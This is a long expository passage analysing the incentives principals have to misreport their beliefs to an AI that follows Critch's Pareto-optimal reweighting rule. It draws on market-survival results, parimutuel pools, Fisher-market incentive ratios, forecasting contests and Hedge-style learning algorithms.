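Claiming certainty is still the best of the three reports after five rounds, but it is the worst after ten. By then it gives her only a 2.8% chance of getting about 91% of the priority, and her share can't exceed 100% however large her relative weight becomes. After fifty rounds, reporting honestly is clearly the best of the three, and even a mild exaggeration to 75% would lower her expected share slightly, to 43%. So with enough rounds, a principal who is indifferent to risk has a selfish reason to be nearly honest.

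### Which traders survive in markets

Patience and beliefs together decide which traders survive in a market, as the first section explained, and relative entropy gives a way to weigh one against the other. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each trader a survival index,

$$\ln\beta-D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $\beta$ is the trader's discount factor, a number below one that is higher for more patient people. They prove that any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market almost surely vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption dwindles to nothing. They build on earlier results of their own and of Alvaro Sandroni, who published necessary conditions for survival in 2000.

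These traders are sincere, but the result also applies to principals who lie. Apart from the discounting, traders' weights in these markets follow the same formula as priority weights. The AI sees only the reported prior, so Alice's weight changes in the same way whether or not she believes her report.

The market result depends on several conditions, and some of them matter for a shared AI:

- Patience can make up for bad forecasts. A trader who put red at 90% could keep up with one who correctly put it at 70% if her discount factor were 17% higher. Critch's rule includes no such term unless the principals' utilities discount the future differently.
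- Traders must be able to bet on every event. Blume and Easley showed in their other paper of that year that accurate traders may fail to win out where some bets are unavailable. Critch's rule meets this condition as far as the weights are concerned, because every observation changes them.
- The total supply of goods must not grow too fast. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy, attitudes to risk also affect who survives, to the advantage of the less risk-averse. If the resources under the AI's control kept growing, a bold principal might therefore do better than the weights alone would suggest.
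- Traders must give some probability to everything that can happen. *The Market Organism* excludes anyone who doesn't, on the grounds that they wouldn't survive anyway. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor who keeps putting nothing on some possible outcome vanishes.

Having the highest survival index is necessary for survival but not sufficient. Easley and colleagues give a condition that is both, for investors who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. It uses regret, the growth an investor missed compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. An investor survives if and only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. Easley and colleagues assume that investors ignore their own effect on prices, which two principals would not do. This doesn't affect how relative weights change once the reports are in, because prices cancel out of the ratio.

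Their condition allows temporary lies. If Alice reports 90% for the first five rounds and her true 70% for all the later ones, her relative weight will typically be a little under half of what it would have been if she had always been honest. That proportion stays fixed once she stops lying, and her honest forecasts keep raising her weight relative to Bob's.

### Who still has a reason to exaggerate

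A principal who needs the AI only for the first few decisions has little reason to worry about the long run. When Alice started with a weight of 1%, claiming certainty gave her the best expected result after five rounds. If she didn't care about any round after the fifth, ruin in the twentieth wouldn't matter to her. A government that faces an election next year or a company with one urgent project might be in this position.

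Some long-lived principals don't want a moderate share of priority either. Suppose Alice's project is worthless to her unless she has at least 90% of the priority after ten rounds. Starting from 1%, she must multiply her relative weight by 891. Even ten reds in a row would multiply it by only 29 if she were honest and by 357 if she reported 90%. If she claimed certainty, they would multiply it by 1,024, so she would have a 2.8% chance of success, while the other two reports give her none. Bob is unlikely to object, because he thinks red and green are equally likely and so puts her chance at 1 in 1,024.

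More rounds make even this principal exaggerate less. Over fifty rounds, she has a 14% chance of reaching 90% of the priority if she reports honestly, a 22% chance if she reports 75%, and almost no chance if she reports certainty. She still exaggerates, but by 5 percentage points instead of 30.

A principal can also gamble with only part of their weight. Alice's prior covers whole sequences of observations, so she could give half of her probability to her honest forecast and half to the claim that every observation will be red. Her relative weight would then be the average of what the two reports would have given her separately. It could never fall below half of what she would have had by reporting honestly, and ten reds in a row would still multiply it by more than 500. Repeated reweighting therefore deters principals from staking all their weight on a dogmatic report, but if they stake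 only part of it, they lose at most a fixed fraction, however long the AI runs.

### Critch's warning

An honest principal still loses weight if she is wrong. If red and green are equally likely and Alice honestly reports her belief of 70%, she will typically have about 1.3% of her original relative weight after fifty rounds. The rule treats her the same as a liar who believes 50% and reports 70%.

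This danger is why Critch warned Filan that his theorem is not a recommendation. He said of following the rule, "I don't think that's how you should do things." Principals with very inaccurate beliefs would keep losing priority at every step. The most likely harm he could imagine from the paper was someone simply running the formula.

Critch illustrated this with the interview itself. A guest might agree to use recording software because he assumes it is safe, then find out later that it had leaked his neighbour's conversations. The same mistake would have led him to agree and caused his loss. Critch saw a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, because people are more willing to cooperate when they can bet on their mistaken beliefs. He didn't claim to know the right balance.

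Filan replied that stock markets already reward better predictors and seem stable, and that people who know little about companies can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch answered that nobody becomes a billionaire that way, and he worried about a world in which the best predictors accumulate most of the resources. Alice could do the equivalent of buying an index fund by copying Bob's report, which would keep her relative weight constant. But she would have to know what Bob had reported, and she would give up any benefit from her own beliefs when they were right.

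Some economists have looked for ways to limit such losses. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a standard for comparing financial markets when traders disagree, and apply it to restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies a different problem, which is that a market selecting only the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have had by averaging people with opposite biases.

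Critch's rule would give principals a reason to withhold information, because a principal who tells a rival something useful improves the rival's forecasts and gives up priority it could have gained. This conflicts with Critch's hope that institutions in charge of powerful AI systems would share what they know, so that none of them lost influence through ignorance.

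## Betting pools run by proxies, and limits on the gain

In the cases so far, principals had to work out for themselves what to report in order to do well. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale described a betting pool in which a proxy does this work. Each bettor gives the proxy a budget and a belief, and the proxy places the bets. The pool follows a version of Critch's rule and belongs to a family of markets for which economists have proved limits on how much a participant can gain by lying.

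### How the proxies settle the odds

The pool uses parimutuel betting, which Joseph Oller invented in 1867 and racetracks still use. All the stakes on a race go into one pot, and the people who backed the winner divide it in proportion to their stakes. A bettor's payout therefore depends on what everyone else bets, which nobody knows until the betting closes. So each proxy moves its client's money to whichever horse offers the best expected payout at the current odds, and the proxies repeat this until no move would raise any client's expected payout.

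Brown and Lin's *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* restates the model, in which the bettors' budgets $b_i$ add up to one. If a fraction $\pi_j$ of all the money is staked on horse $j$, each unit staked on $j$ pays $1/\pi_j$ when $j$ wins. Bettor $i$, who gives $j$ a probability of $p_{ij}$, expects $p_{ij}/\pi_j$ from that unit. The pool is in equilibrium when each bettor's whole budget is on horses with the highest expected payout for that bettor. Eisenberg and Gale proved that equilibrium odds always exist and are unique. Brown and Lin add that the odds almost surely converge to the same values without proxies if bettors arrive one at a time and each stakes a dollar on the best horse at the odds they see.

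Ann and Bill can use the pool to divide the two dollars they received jointly. Ann gives a high oil price a probability of 2/3, and Bill gives it 80%. Each has a budget of one dollar. Bill's proxy stakes the whole dollar on a high price. Ann's proxy stakes 33 cents on a high price and 67 cents on a low one, which puts 2/3 of the pool's money on a high price. At those odds, Ann expects the same return from either bet. If the price is high, Bill gets $1.50 and Ann gets 50 cents. If it is low, Ann gets both dollars. Based on their own beliefs, Ann expects one dollar and Bill expects $1.20.

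The odds in this example equal Ann's belief, and they would be the same if Bill were 99% sure instead of 80%. Eisenberg and Gale noticed that the settled odds sometimes don't depend on what some of the bettors believe.

### A weighted sum with weights set by the budgets

Let $x_{ij}$ be the share of the pot that bettor $i$ receives if $j$ wins, and let $U_i=\sum_j p_{ij}x_{ij}$ be the share $i$ expects. Eisenberg and Gale's programme chooses the shares that maximise

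$$\sum_i b_i\ln U_i,$$

subject to the shares for each horse adding up to no more than one. The solution is the division of the pot that the proxies arrive at.

The logarithm makes this look different from Critch's sum, but the two agree at the solution. Raising $U_i$ by a small amount raises the total by $b_i/U_i$ times that amount. If no small change can improve the total, then no small change can improve

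$$\sum_i w_iU_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{b_i}{U_i},$$

with the weights held at their final values. Since this second sum is linear in the shares, no large change can improve it either. It is Critch's weighted sum, so the division is Pareto-optimal.

When Ann expects $1.00 and Bill expects $1.20 from equal budgets, Ann's weight is 1.2 times Bill's. After a high price, her priority is 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8 and his is also 0.8, so they share the money. After a low price, her priority is 0.4 and his is 0.2, so she takes all of it.

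When the AI gave Ann and Bill permanent equal weights, Ann expected only 67 cents if she was honest. The pool instead fixes their budgets, which then determine the weights. A bettor who would otherwise do badly has a low $U_i$ and therefore receives a higher weight, so Ann expects to keep at least what her dollar was worth.

Ann therefore gains less by lying in the pool than she did under equal weights, where she doubled her expected payoff by reporting an 85% chance of a high price. In the pool, her best report is just under 80%, which moves the odds to the same figure and makes bets on a low price cheaper. She then expects almost $1.17, a gain of 17%, and Bill expects hardly more than his original dollar. The policy is still Pareto-optimal because, as before, Ann gets everything after a low price and they share after a high one.

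### What the pool guarantees

Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, show that the pool has six desirable properties:

- Honest bettors never expect to lose by taking part.
- The pool pays out exactly what it takes in.
- It is Pareto-optimal, in the sense that no side bet could help one bettor without hurting another.
- Payouts don't depend on who the bettors are.
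- Nobody gains by splitting into several false identities, and people with the same report gain nothing by merging.
- Nobody prefers the bets of another person if their own budget would have covered them.

Under a mild condition on the reports, no other betting scheme has all six properties. The fifth would matter for an AI shared by governments, because a government could otherwise register each of its ministries as a separate principal.

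Honest reporting is missing from the list because it conflicts with the first three properties. Freeman and Pennock proved this with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan in 2017, showing that no scheme can be Pareto-optimal while also never losing money, never making an honest bettor expect a loss and never rewarding a lie. *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, which contains the proof, describes the trade-off in earlier honest schemes: they left people with unspent budgets when further bets would have suited both sides.

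A bettor in the pool can gain by lying because the lie moves the odds. Freeman and Pennock give an example with three bettors who stake a dollar each and believe that an event is 40%, 67% and 80% likely. The middle bettor's belief sets the odds, so they expect no profit from betting. If they report 60% instead, the odds drop to 60%, and the bets their proxy then buys are worth about 6 cents more than they cost.

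All profitable lies in the pool have this form. The lie must move the bettor's report from one side of the honest odds to the other, or start from a report exactly at those odds, as Ann's was. The false report must also become the new odds. A bettor already on one side of the odds gains nothing by exaggerating further in that direction. Bill, who already has his whole dollar on a high price, would get the same bets if he reported 95%.

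To see how often such chances arise, Freeman and Pennock took forecasts from an online contest on 1,643 American football matches and gave the forecasters made-up budgets. With very unequal budgets, only 55 of the 82,150 bettors they checked could have gained by lying. Those 55 had on average about 119 times the typical budget, and they would have gained only 1% to 2% of their stakes. With equal budgets, nobody could have gained by lying.

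Those pools had at least 64 bettors, and few shared AIs would have so many principals. When the researchers cut the pools to ten bettors, about one bettor in ten could profit by lying. But these bettors knew everyone else's report. A bettor who lies after guessing wrong about the other reports may end up with bets at odds that are good according to the false report but bad according to the bettor's true belief.

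### The pool as a market

The betting pool is a special case of what economists call a Fisher market. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for several divisible goods, with one unit of each available. They spend all their money because it has no other use to them. Prices adjust until every good is sold and each buyer has the bundle they like best among those they can afford. In the betting pool, the goods are claims on the pot, one for each horse, and the prices are the odds.

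Proxies already run markets of this kind. Li and Tang (2024), in *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*, describe online advertising, in which advertisers give a budget to software that bids for them. They find that an advertiser who simply divides the budget among platforms in proportion to what each one delivered last time gets at least half of the best possible result. The advertising platforms, which supply the software, are harder to trust, because a platform can raise its revenue to as much as five times what it earns at the market equilibrium and can easily work out how.

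Alice and Bob's computing time fits the model too. Treat the day's computing time after red as one good and after green as another, and let the budgets be the starting weights. Each partner's certainty equivalent was $\prod_o s(o)^{p(o)}$, where $p(o)$ is their probability for observation $o$ and $s(o)$ is their share of the time after it. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas utility, with the probabilities as its exponents. The logarithm of the certainty equivalent is the expected logarithm of the share, so Eisenberg and Gale's programme becomes

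$$\sum_i b_i\sum_o p_i(o)\ln s_i(o).$$

This is Critch's sum for principals with logarithmic utility, and the budgets are now the weights. The market divides shares by the same formula the AI used, in proportion to budget times probability.

*Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example that uses the same numbers as the case of the two partners, each 75% sure of opposite colours. If one buyer reports even odds, their utility rises from 0.570 to 0.586, slightly below the 0.592 from the best lone report.

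### How much one liar can gain

Ning Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Jie Zhang introduced the incentive ratio in 2011. A year later, with Hongyang Zhang, they proved in *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* that the ratio is less than 2 for buyers with linear utility and at most $e^{1/e}$, or about 1.44, for Cobb-Douglas buyers. In both cases, some examples come arbitrarily close to the limit.

The second limit applies directly to Alice. Suppose she multiplies her true probability for observation $o$ by $r(o)$. Where $r$ is above one, her share grows by at most a factor of $r$, because her own report also adds to the total she is competing against. Where $r$ is below one, her share falls or stays the same. Her certainty equivalent therefore grows by at most the product of $r(o)^{p(o)}$ over the observations she has raised. The logarithm of any positive $r$ is at most $r/e$, so

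$$\ln(\text{gain})\le\sum_o p(o)\ln r(o)\le\frac1e\sum_o p(o)\,r(o)\le\frac1e.$$

The last step holds because $p(o)r(o)$ is the probability she reports, and her reported probabilities can't add up to more than one. To get close to the limit, she has to put nearly all of her reported probability on one observation and multiply her true probability for it by $e$, so her true probability must be about $1/e$, or 37%.

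For linear utility, Chen and colleagues use the honest prices to value the bundle Alice gets by lying. The goods that did not become cheaper after the lie are worth at most her budget, since she paid at least that much for them. On the goods that did become cheaper, the other buyers now spend at least as much as before, so they leave her no more than she had when she was honest, which was also worth at most her budget. The whole bundle is therefore worth at most two budgets at the honest prices. Her honest bundle already gave her the best value for money at those prices, so lying can at most double her utility.

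A buyer's gain is also limited to a factor of 2 minus the buyer's share of all the money, so a buyer with a larger budget has less to gain. A partner with 90% of the money could gain no more than 10%.

If principals have linear utility, meaning they care only about their expected share, fixing budgets protects them from large manipulation, but fixing weights does not. Under Critch's fixed weights, a junior partner's proportional gain had no limit when each decision went entirely to one side, because she got nothing when she was honest. The pool never leaves an honest bettor with nothing. With logarithmic utility the two arrangements are the same, and the limit of 1.44 applies to both.

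### The principal who believes 37%

For a case near that limit, suppose Alice has 5% of the starting weight and logarithmic utility. The AI will observe either A or B. Everyone else is certain of A and says so, but Alice thinks A is 37% likely.

If she is honest, her priority on A is 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.0185 against 0.95 for the others, so she gets 1.9% of the computing time after A. After B she gets all of it, since nobody else has any priority there. If she instead reports that A is almost certain, her priority on A rises to almost 0.05, which gives her almost 5% of the time after A. She still gets all of it after B, because her priority there is now tiny but everyone else's is zero.

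| Alice's report for A | Her share after A | Her share after B | Her certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, honest | 1.9% | 100% | 0.231 |
| Almost 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 0.330 |

She gains 43% by claiming to be nearly certain of an outcome she thinks will probably not happen, which makes her appear to agree with everybody else. With 1% of the weight instead of 5%, she would gain 44%.

The earlier result that a junior partner with logarithmic utility has no reason to lie assumed that her share stayed small whatever the AI observed. Here she gets everything after B. Reporting more than a tiny probability for B gains her nothing, so she moves the rest to A without losing anything.

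The others lose about 3% of their computing time after A, and no policy would have been better for both them and Alice. If Alice had been honest, she would have got the same result with 12.5% of the starting weight, so lying had the same effect as taking more weight than she had agreed to.

The gain shrinks quickly if the others assign even a little probability to B. The table gives Alice's best report in each case, with her belief and starting weight unchanged.

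| The others' reported probability for B | Alice's best report for A | Her gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 94% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 27% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% |

An AI that refused to accept probabilities below 1% would therefore remove most of Alice's gain in this example. The limit would constrain the others, who are honest and certain of A, but would not affect Alice's honest report.

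The worst case for linear utility also involves imitation. Suppose Alice has 10% of the budget in the pool and thinks A is 90% likely, while Bob has the rest and thinks A is 99% likely. If both are honest, the odds settle at Alice's belief, and she expects 10% of the pot. If she reports 98.9% instead, the price of B drops from 10% of the pot to about 1%. She still buys all of B but can now spend the rest of her budget on A, so she expects 18% of the pot.

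Such cases seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues drew budgets and preferences at random for markets of 10 to 30 buyers and tried 1,000 random lies for one buyer in each market. Often none of the lies helped, and the largest gain they found was 15%. A buyer who calculated the best lie instead of guessing could gain more than that. The gain also depends on the number of principals. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, conclude that a buyer's gain shrinks to nothing in large markets.

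The limits can fail altogether for other utility functions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the second buyer strongly wants a certain amount of one good and cares little for more. When the other good becomes cheaper, this buyer doesn't spend more on that good, which breaks the argument for the limit of 2. A rival with 1% of the budget can then raise her utility from 0.01 to at least 0.5 by misstating only how much she values each good. For a principal, this would mean misstating a probability.

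### Starting with holdings instead of budgets

Both kinds of limit assume that a participant's budget is a fixed amount of money. In an exchange economy, people start with goods, so their budgets depend on the prices of those goods. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) shows that no general limit on the gain from lying exists in this setting.

Principals might be in this position if each already controlled what happens after certain events. Suppose Alice's data centre has power only on windy days and Bob's only on calm ones, and they let a shared AI pool the computing time at market prices. Alice thinks wind is 50% likely, Bob thinks it is 1% likely, and both have logarithmic utility. If both are honest, Alice keeps half of her own computing time on a windy day and gets 1% of Bob's on a calm one, so her certainty equivalent is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.01}=0.071$.

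If Alice reports 99.9% for wind, she keeps nearly all her own computing time and still gets 1% of Bob's, because he sells that share at any price. Her certainty equivalent rises by 41%. If she reports exactly 100%, she no longer wants any of Bob's time, so its price falls to zero and he can't afford any of hers. In the equilibrium that Polak uses, Alice gets everything on both kinds of day, which is 14 times better for her than reporting honestly. That factor grows without limit as Bob's belief in wind approaches zero.

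The jump from 41% to 14-fold depends on how the AI breaks a tie. Bob has no computing time on windy days, so his utility is already at its minimum, and he doesn't mind losing his calm days as well. The same prices would also be consistent with Alice and Bob each keeping what they brought. Polak defines the ratio by comparing the liar's best equilibrium with the worst one under honesty, and in his linear example the other participant doesn't want any of the goods. He concedes that this example may reflect the choice of equilibrium more than strategy.

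For Cobb-Douglas utilities, a limit returns if everyone starts with at least a little of everything.

| Utility | Participants start with budgets | Participants start with holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | No limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, two goods | 1.44 | 1.44 if everyone holds some of each, otherwise no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, three or more goods | 1.44 | At most the number of goods, if everyone holds some of each |

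Even then, holdings give a liar an extra advantage. In Polak's three-good example, one participant owns 99% of the first good and 1% of each of the other two. Her exponents, read as beliefs, give the three events probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. She reports 85%, 10% and 5%, and gains 50%. Overstating the probability of the first event raises the price of the good she owns almost all of, and her share of all the wealth in the market rises from 34% to 72%.

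Principals' reports can also affect their priority if their starting weights depend on what their contributions are worth. The value of control over windy days depends on how likely people say wind is, so a principal's report can raise her weight as well as determine how that weight is used. Principals can prevent this by agreeing on the weights before anyone states a prior, as Critch's theorem assumes.

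### When every buyer misreports

In *The Fisher Market Game*, Brânzei, Chen and colleagues study what happens when every buyer chooses a report strategically. They prove that an equilibrium always exists for Cobb-Douglas buyers if at least two buyers want each good. The 37% example doesn't meet this condition because only Alice wants B. Whatever she reports for B, a smaller number would serve her slightly better, so she has no best response.

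They also compare the total utility in the worst equilibrium with the highest total that any allocation could give. With $n$ Cobb-Douglas buyers, the ratio of the first to the second can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For linear utilities, they show that the worst-case ratio is between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$.

In the example behind the Cobb-Douglas figure, nobody lies, and honesty is an equilibrium. Put in terms of a shared AI, there are 10 possible events and 110 principals with equal weights. Ten principals are each certain of a different event, and the other hundred think all ten are equally likely. Whichever event occurs, the AI gives one eleventh of the resource to the principal who was certain of it and divides the rest equally among the hundred. The certainty equivalents add up to 1.8. If, in nine of the events, the AI instead gave the whole resource to the principal who was certain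 of that event, the total would be 9.

The hundred would then have almost nothing, so they would never agree to the change. The honest outcome is Pareto-optimal, and its total is low because it respects everyone's budget. The earlier result on Trading Post is a better guide to the damage done by lying, since it compares geometric means and shows that strategic play lowers the geometric mean by at most half.

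Buyers with linear utilities may lose nothing when they all lie. Adsul and co-authors found in 2010 that when at least two buyers want each good, there is an equilibrium in which all the buyers submit the same report and receive what they would have received if they had all been honest. Identical reports create ties everywhere, which their model breaks according to the buyers' true preferences. Brânzei and colleagues call this assumption somewhat artificial, because whoever runs a real market doesn't know the true preferences.

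## Forecasters and learning systems rewarded for relative accuracy

A principal can calculate which lies would benefit them, but that doesn't tell us whether people actually tell such lies. Forecasting contests are the closest comparison, because contestants state probabilities and win by being more accurate than their rivals. Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem, in which an algorithm gives more weight to experts who predicted well and the experts want that weight.

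### Contests with a single prize

Contest organisers often give each entrant a proper score for every event and award the prize to whoever has the highest total. Honesty would be the best strategy if entrants were paid their scores, but it may not be when only the highest total wins. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single event. One forecaster believes the event is 80% likely and her rival believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports more than 90% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

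With two entrants and one event, whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability scores better. That person would also have more priority under Critch's rule with equal starting weights. The contest therefore creates the same incentives as a shared AI that gives everything to one side. Ann doubled her expected payoff this way when she reported 85% against Bill's 80%.

The rival can respond by reporting an even higher probability. Because both forecasters expect the same outcome, each tries to exceed the other's report until both claim certainty. If the organiser breaks ties by lot, each then wins half the time. Neither would lower their report, because the forecaster with the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. Alice and Bob, however, both moved towards even odds, because they expected different colours and each had more priority than they needed on their own colour.

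When a contest has a third forecaster, an honest one can have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster reports 50%, and her rivals report 90% and 10%. She is the most accurate, but one of her rivals wins whatever happens. If she claimed certainty either way, she would have a 50% chance of winning. Under Critch's rule with equal weights, she would do better by being honest. Reporting 50% would give her a third of the priority after either outcome, while claiming certainty would give her half after one outcome and none after the other, or a quarter on average.

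Many contestants care about their score as well as their rank. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters report on one event, and each values both a proper score and a bonus for predicting better than the other. When they compete for rank, they typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Strategic forecasting may even help whoever uses the forecasts. In a model where forecasters have both shared and private information, Lichtendahl and co-authors found in 2013 that a simple average of such strategic forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. The likely reason is that honest forecasters all rely on the shared information, so a simple average gives it too much weight. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averaging and can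 use honest reports. Principals who share an AI would not get this benefit anyway, because Critch's rule never averages their forecasts.

### Why contestants lean on private information

*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's model of a contest in which a very large number of forecasters estimate a quantity and those who come closest share the prize. The forecasters start with the same beliefs about the quantity, and each receives a private signal equal to the true value plus a random error. In equilibrium, they give their own signals more weight than an honest forecast would.

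The size of the effect follows from the assumptions. Suppose the shared belief is a normal distribution with an average of zero, and that it and the signals each have a variance of one. After a signal of $s$, an honest forecaster reports $s/2$. Suppose everyone instead reports $Cs$, for some fraction $C$. A forecaster who reports $m$ expects a prize proportional to how likely she thinks $m$ is, divided by how many rivals would also be at $m$ if it were correct. Taking logarithms and dropping constants, she maximises

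$$-\Big(m-\frac s2\Big)^2+\frac{m^2(1-C)^2}{2C^2}.$$

The first term is her own belief about the quantity. The second grows as she moves away from the shared average, where the crowd is thinner. At the maximum,

$$s-2m+\frac{m(1-C)^2}{C^2}=0.$$

In equilibrium she also reports $m=Cs$, which gives $C^2+C=1$, so $C$ is about 0.618. She moves about 62% of the way from the shared average to her signal instead of 50%. If the shared average were 100 and her signal 110, she would report 106.2 instead of 105.

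The forecaster accepts a slightly lower chance of being right so that, if she wins, she shares the prize with fewer people. Similarly, a junior partner who wants the largest expected share of priority bets on the observation for which her probability is highest relative to Bob's. But the contest prize is worth the same whatever the true value turns out to be, while extra priority can be worth a great deal after one observation and nothing after another.

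Experts who want a good reputation may distort their reports in either direction. Valsecchi describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which a manager knows his own ability and makes a series of investments that others can see. The manager overreacts to new information at first, because better managers have more precise information to act on. Later he reacts too little, because a large change would suggest that his earlier decisions were wrong. Critch's rule does not itself penalize changing a forecast.

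### Evidence from real forecasters

The clearest observed case of a forecaster distorting his forecasts to win comes from Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. Its 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, according to Frongillo and colleagues. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained his method in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. His account doesn't establish how much he distorted his forecasts or how common the practice is.

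Weather forecasters who serve the public overstate small chances of rain, a tendency called the "wet bias". *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites a 2008 study of this bias by Bickel and Kim. Forecasters might report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike unexpected rain. In doing so, they understate their confidence that it will stay dry. The bias shows that professionals misreport when they benefit from it, but it is little evidence about the effects of rivalry, because these forecasters are trying to please their customers.

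*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines the incentives on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, and mostly proves what a forecaster could gain instead of measuring what forecasters do. It shows that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell isn't proper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes improve their expected score by reporting a much higher probability than they believe. Metaculus tournaments give money to the top few places, which encourages entrants to distort their forecasts for a better chance of placing.

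Metaculus's main leaderboard instead rewards people for predicting on many questions. One of the two authors, himself a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. Such copying would be a form of understatement. The authors also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters was less accurate per question than the community. This is consistent with people earning a high rank through volume, but it doesn't show that anyone copied.

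Competitors can also mislead one another instead of misreporting their own beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen describe a suspicious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought that the pollsters mainly wanted attention and secondarily wanted to move the market. Critch's rule gives principals a reason to withhold information from a rival, and for the same reason they might mislead a rival who hasn't yet reported their beliefs.

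Betting pools are a natural place to look for larger samples. Andrew Metrick published a study of strategic behaviour in college basketball pools in 1996, and Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer published one on laboratory betting markets in 2012. The Kaggle interview and the wet bias show that some forecasters misreport, but not how far people exaggerate when a better forecast brings more influence over a shared decision.

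### Critch's rule as a learning algorithm

In the standard machine-learning problem, several experts give probabilities in each round, and a learner combines them or picks one expert. The learner then sees the outcome and changes the experts' weights. A loss function measures how bad each forecast was. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

Hedge is a common algorithm for this problem and belongs to a family called multiplicative weights. As Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, describe it, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ after every round. Here $\ell$ is the expert's loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ determines how quickly the weights change. If $q(o)$ is the probability that the expert gave to what happened, the logarithmic loss is $-\ln q(o)$. With a learning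 rate of one, the expert's new weight is

$$w\,e^{-(-\ln q(o))}=w\,q(o).$$

Critch's AI uses this same factor, so it changes its principals' weights exactly as Hedge would change those of experts. However, it uses the weights to combine utilities instead of forecasts.

A learner that used these weights to average the principals' forecasts would give the whole sequence of observations a probability of $\sum_i w_iQ_i$, where $w_i$ is principal $i$'s starting weight and $Q_i$ is the probability that principal $i$ reported for that sequence. This sum is at least $w_iQ_i$, so the learner's total logarithmic loss is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$ more than that principal's. With two principals who start with equal weights, the limit is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however many rounds there are. This limit applies only to the principals' reports, so if they lied, it can't be used to tell how well the learner would have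 done with their true beliefs.

An expert who wanted the lowest expected loss would report honestly, but one who wants the highest expected weight may not. The exponential in Hedge cancels the logarithm in the loss, leaving the same linear reward that led a junior partner to claim certainty.

A lower learning rate reduces this temptation. Suppose Alice has a small weight, wants the largest expected share after one round, and faces a rival who reports even odds. Her expected share is then proportional to $\sum_o p(o)q(o)^\eta$, where $p$ is her true belief. For a learning rate below one, she should adjust her report until an extra point is worth the same on every observation, which gives

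$$q(o)\propto p(o)^{1/(1-\eta)}.$$

The table shows her best report if she believes red is 70% likely. It also shows how much her weight relative to Bob's would grow over fifty rounds if she reported honestly and red came up 35 times, as she would expect.

| Learning rate | Alice's best one-round report | Growth in relative weight if honest, after 35 reds and 15 greens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 1.5 times |
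| 0.25 | 76% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 84% | 7.8 times |
| 0.75 | 97% | 22 times |
| 1 (Critch's rule) | 100% | 61 times |

Slower learning makes Alice nearly honest, but it also delays the shift of priority towards the better predictor. An AI with a learning rate below one no longer follows Critch's rule, so its policy will generally not be Pareto-optimal even if everyone is honest.

### Experts who want to keep their weight

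Roughgarden and Schrijvers study experts who choose their reports to maximise their expected weight. Their motivating example is FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and published ratings of the pollsters. They prove that an expert always does best by being honest if and only if the factor that multiplies the expert's weight is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a group of experts also can't raise their combined expected weight by lying together.

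Their main example of failure uses absolute loss, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The standard algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by one minus $\eta$ times this loss. An expert who thinks an event is 49% likely then reports 0%, because that minimizes their expected loss. If another expert is certain that the event will happen, the learner receives reports of 0% and 100%, which tie, although the experts' true beliefs average about 75%.

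With a learning rate of one, the factor in this algorithm is also the probability reported for what happened, so it is Critch's factor again. Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider only learning rates below one half, but this doesn't make their experts any more honest. The factor becomes

$$1-\eta+\eta q(o),$$

which still rises by the same amount with each point of reported probability. Lowering the learning rate in Hedge makes extra confidence worth less and less, whereas lowering it here only makes every point worth less by the same proportion.

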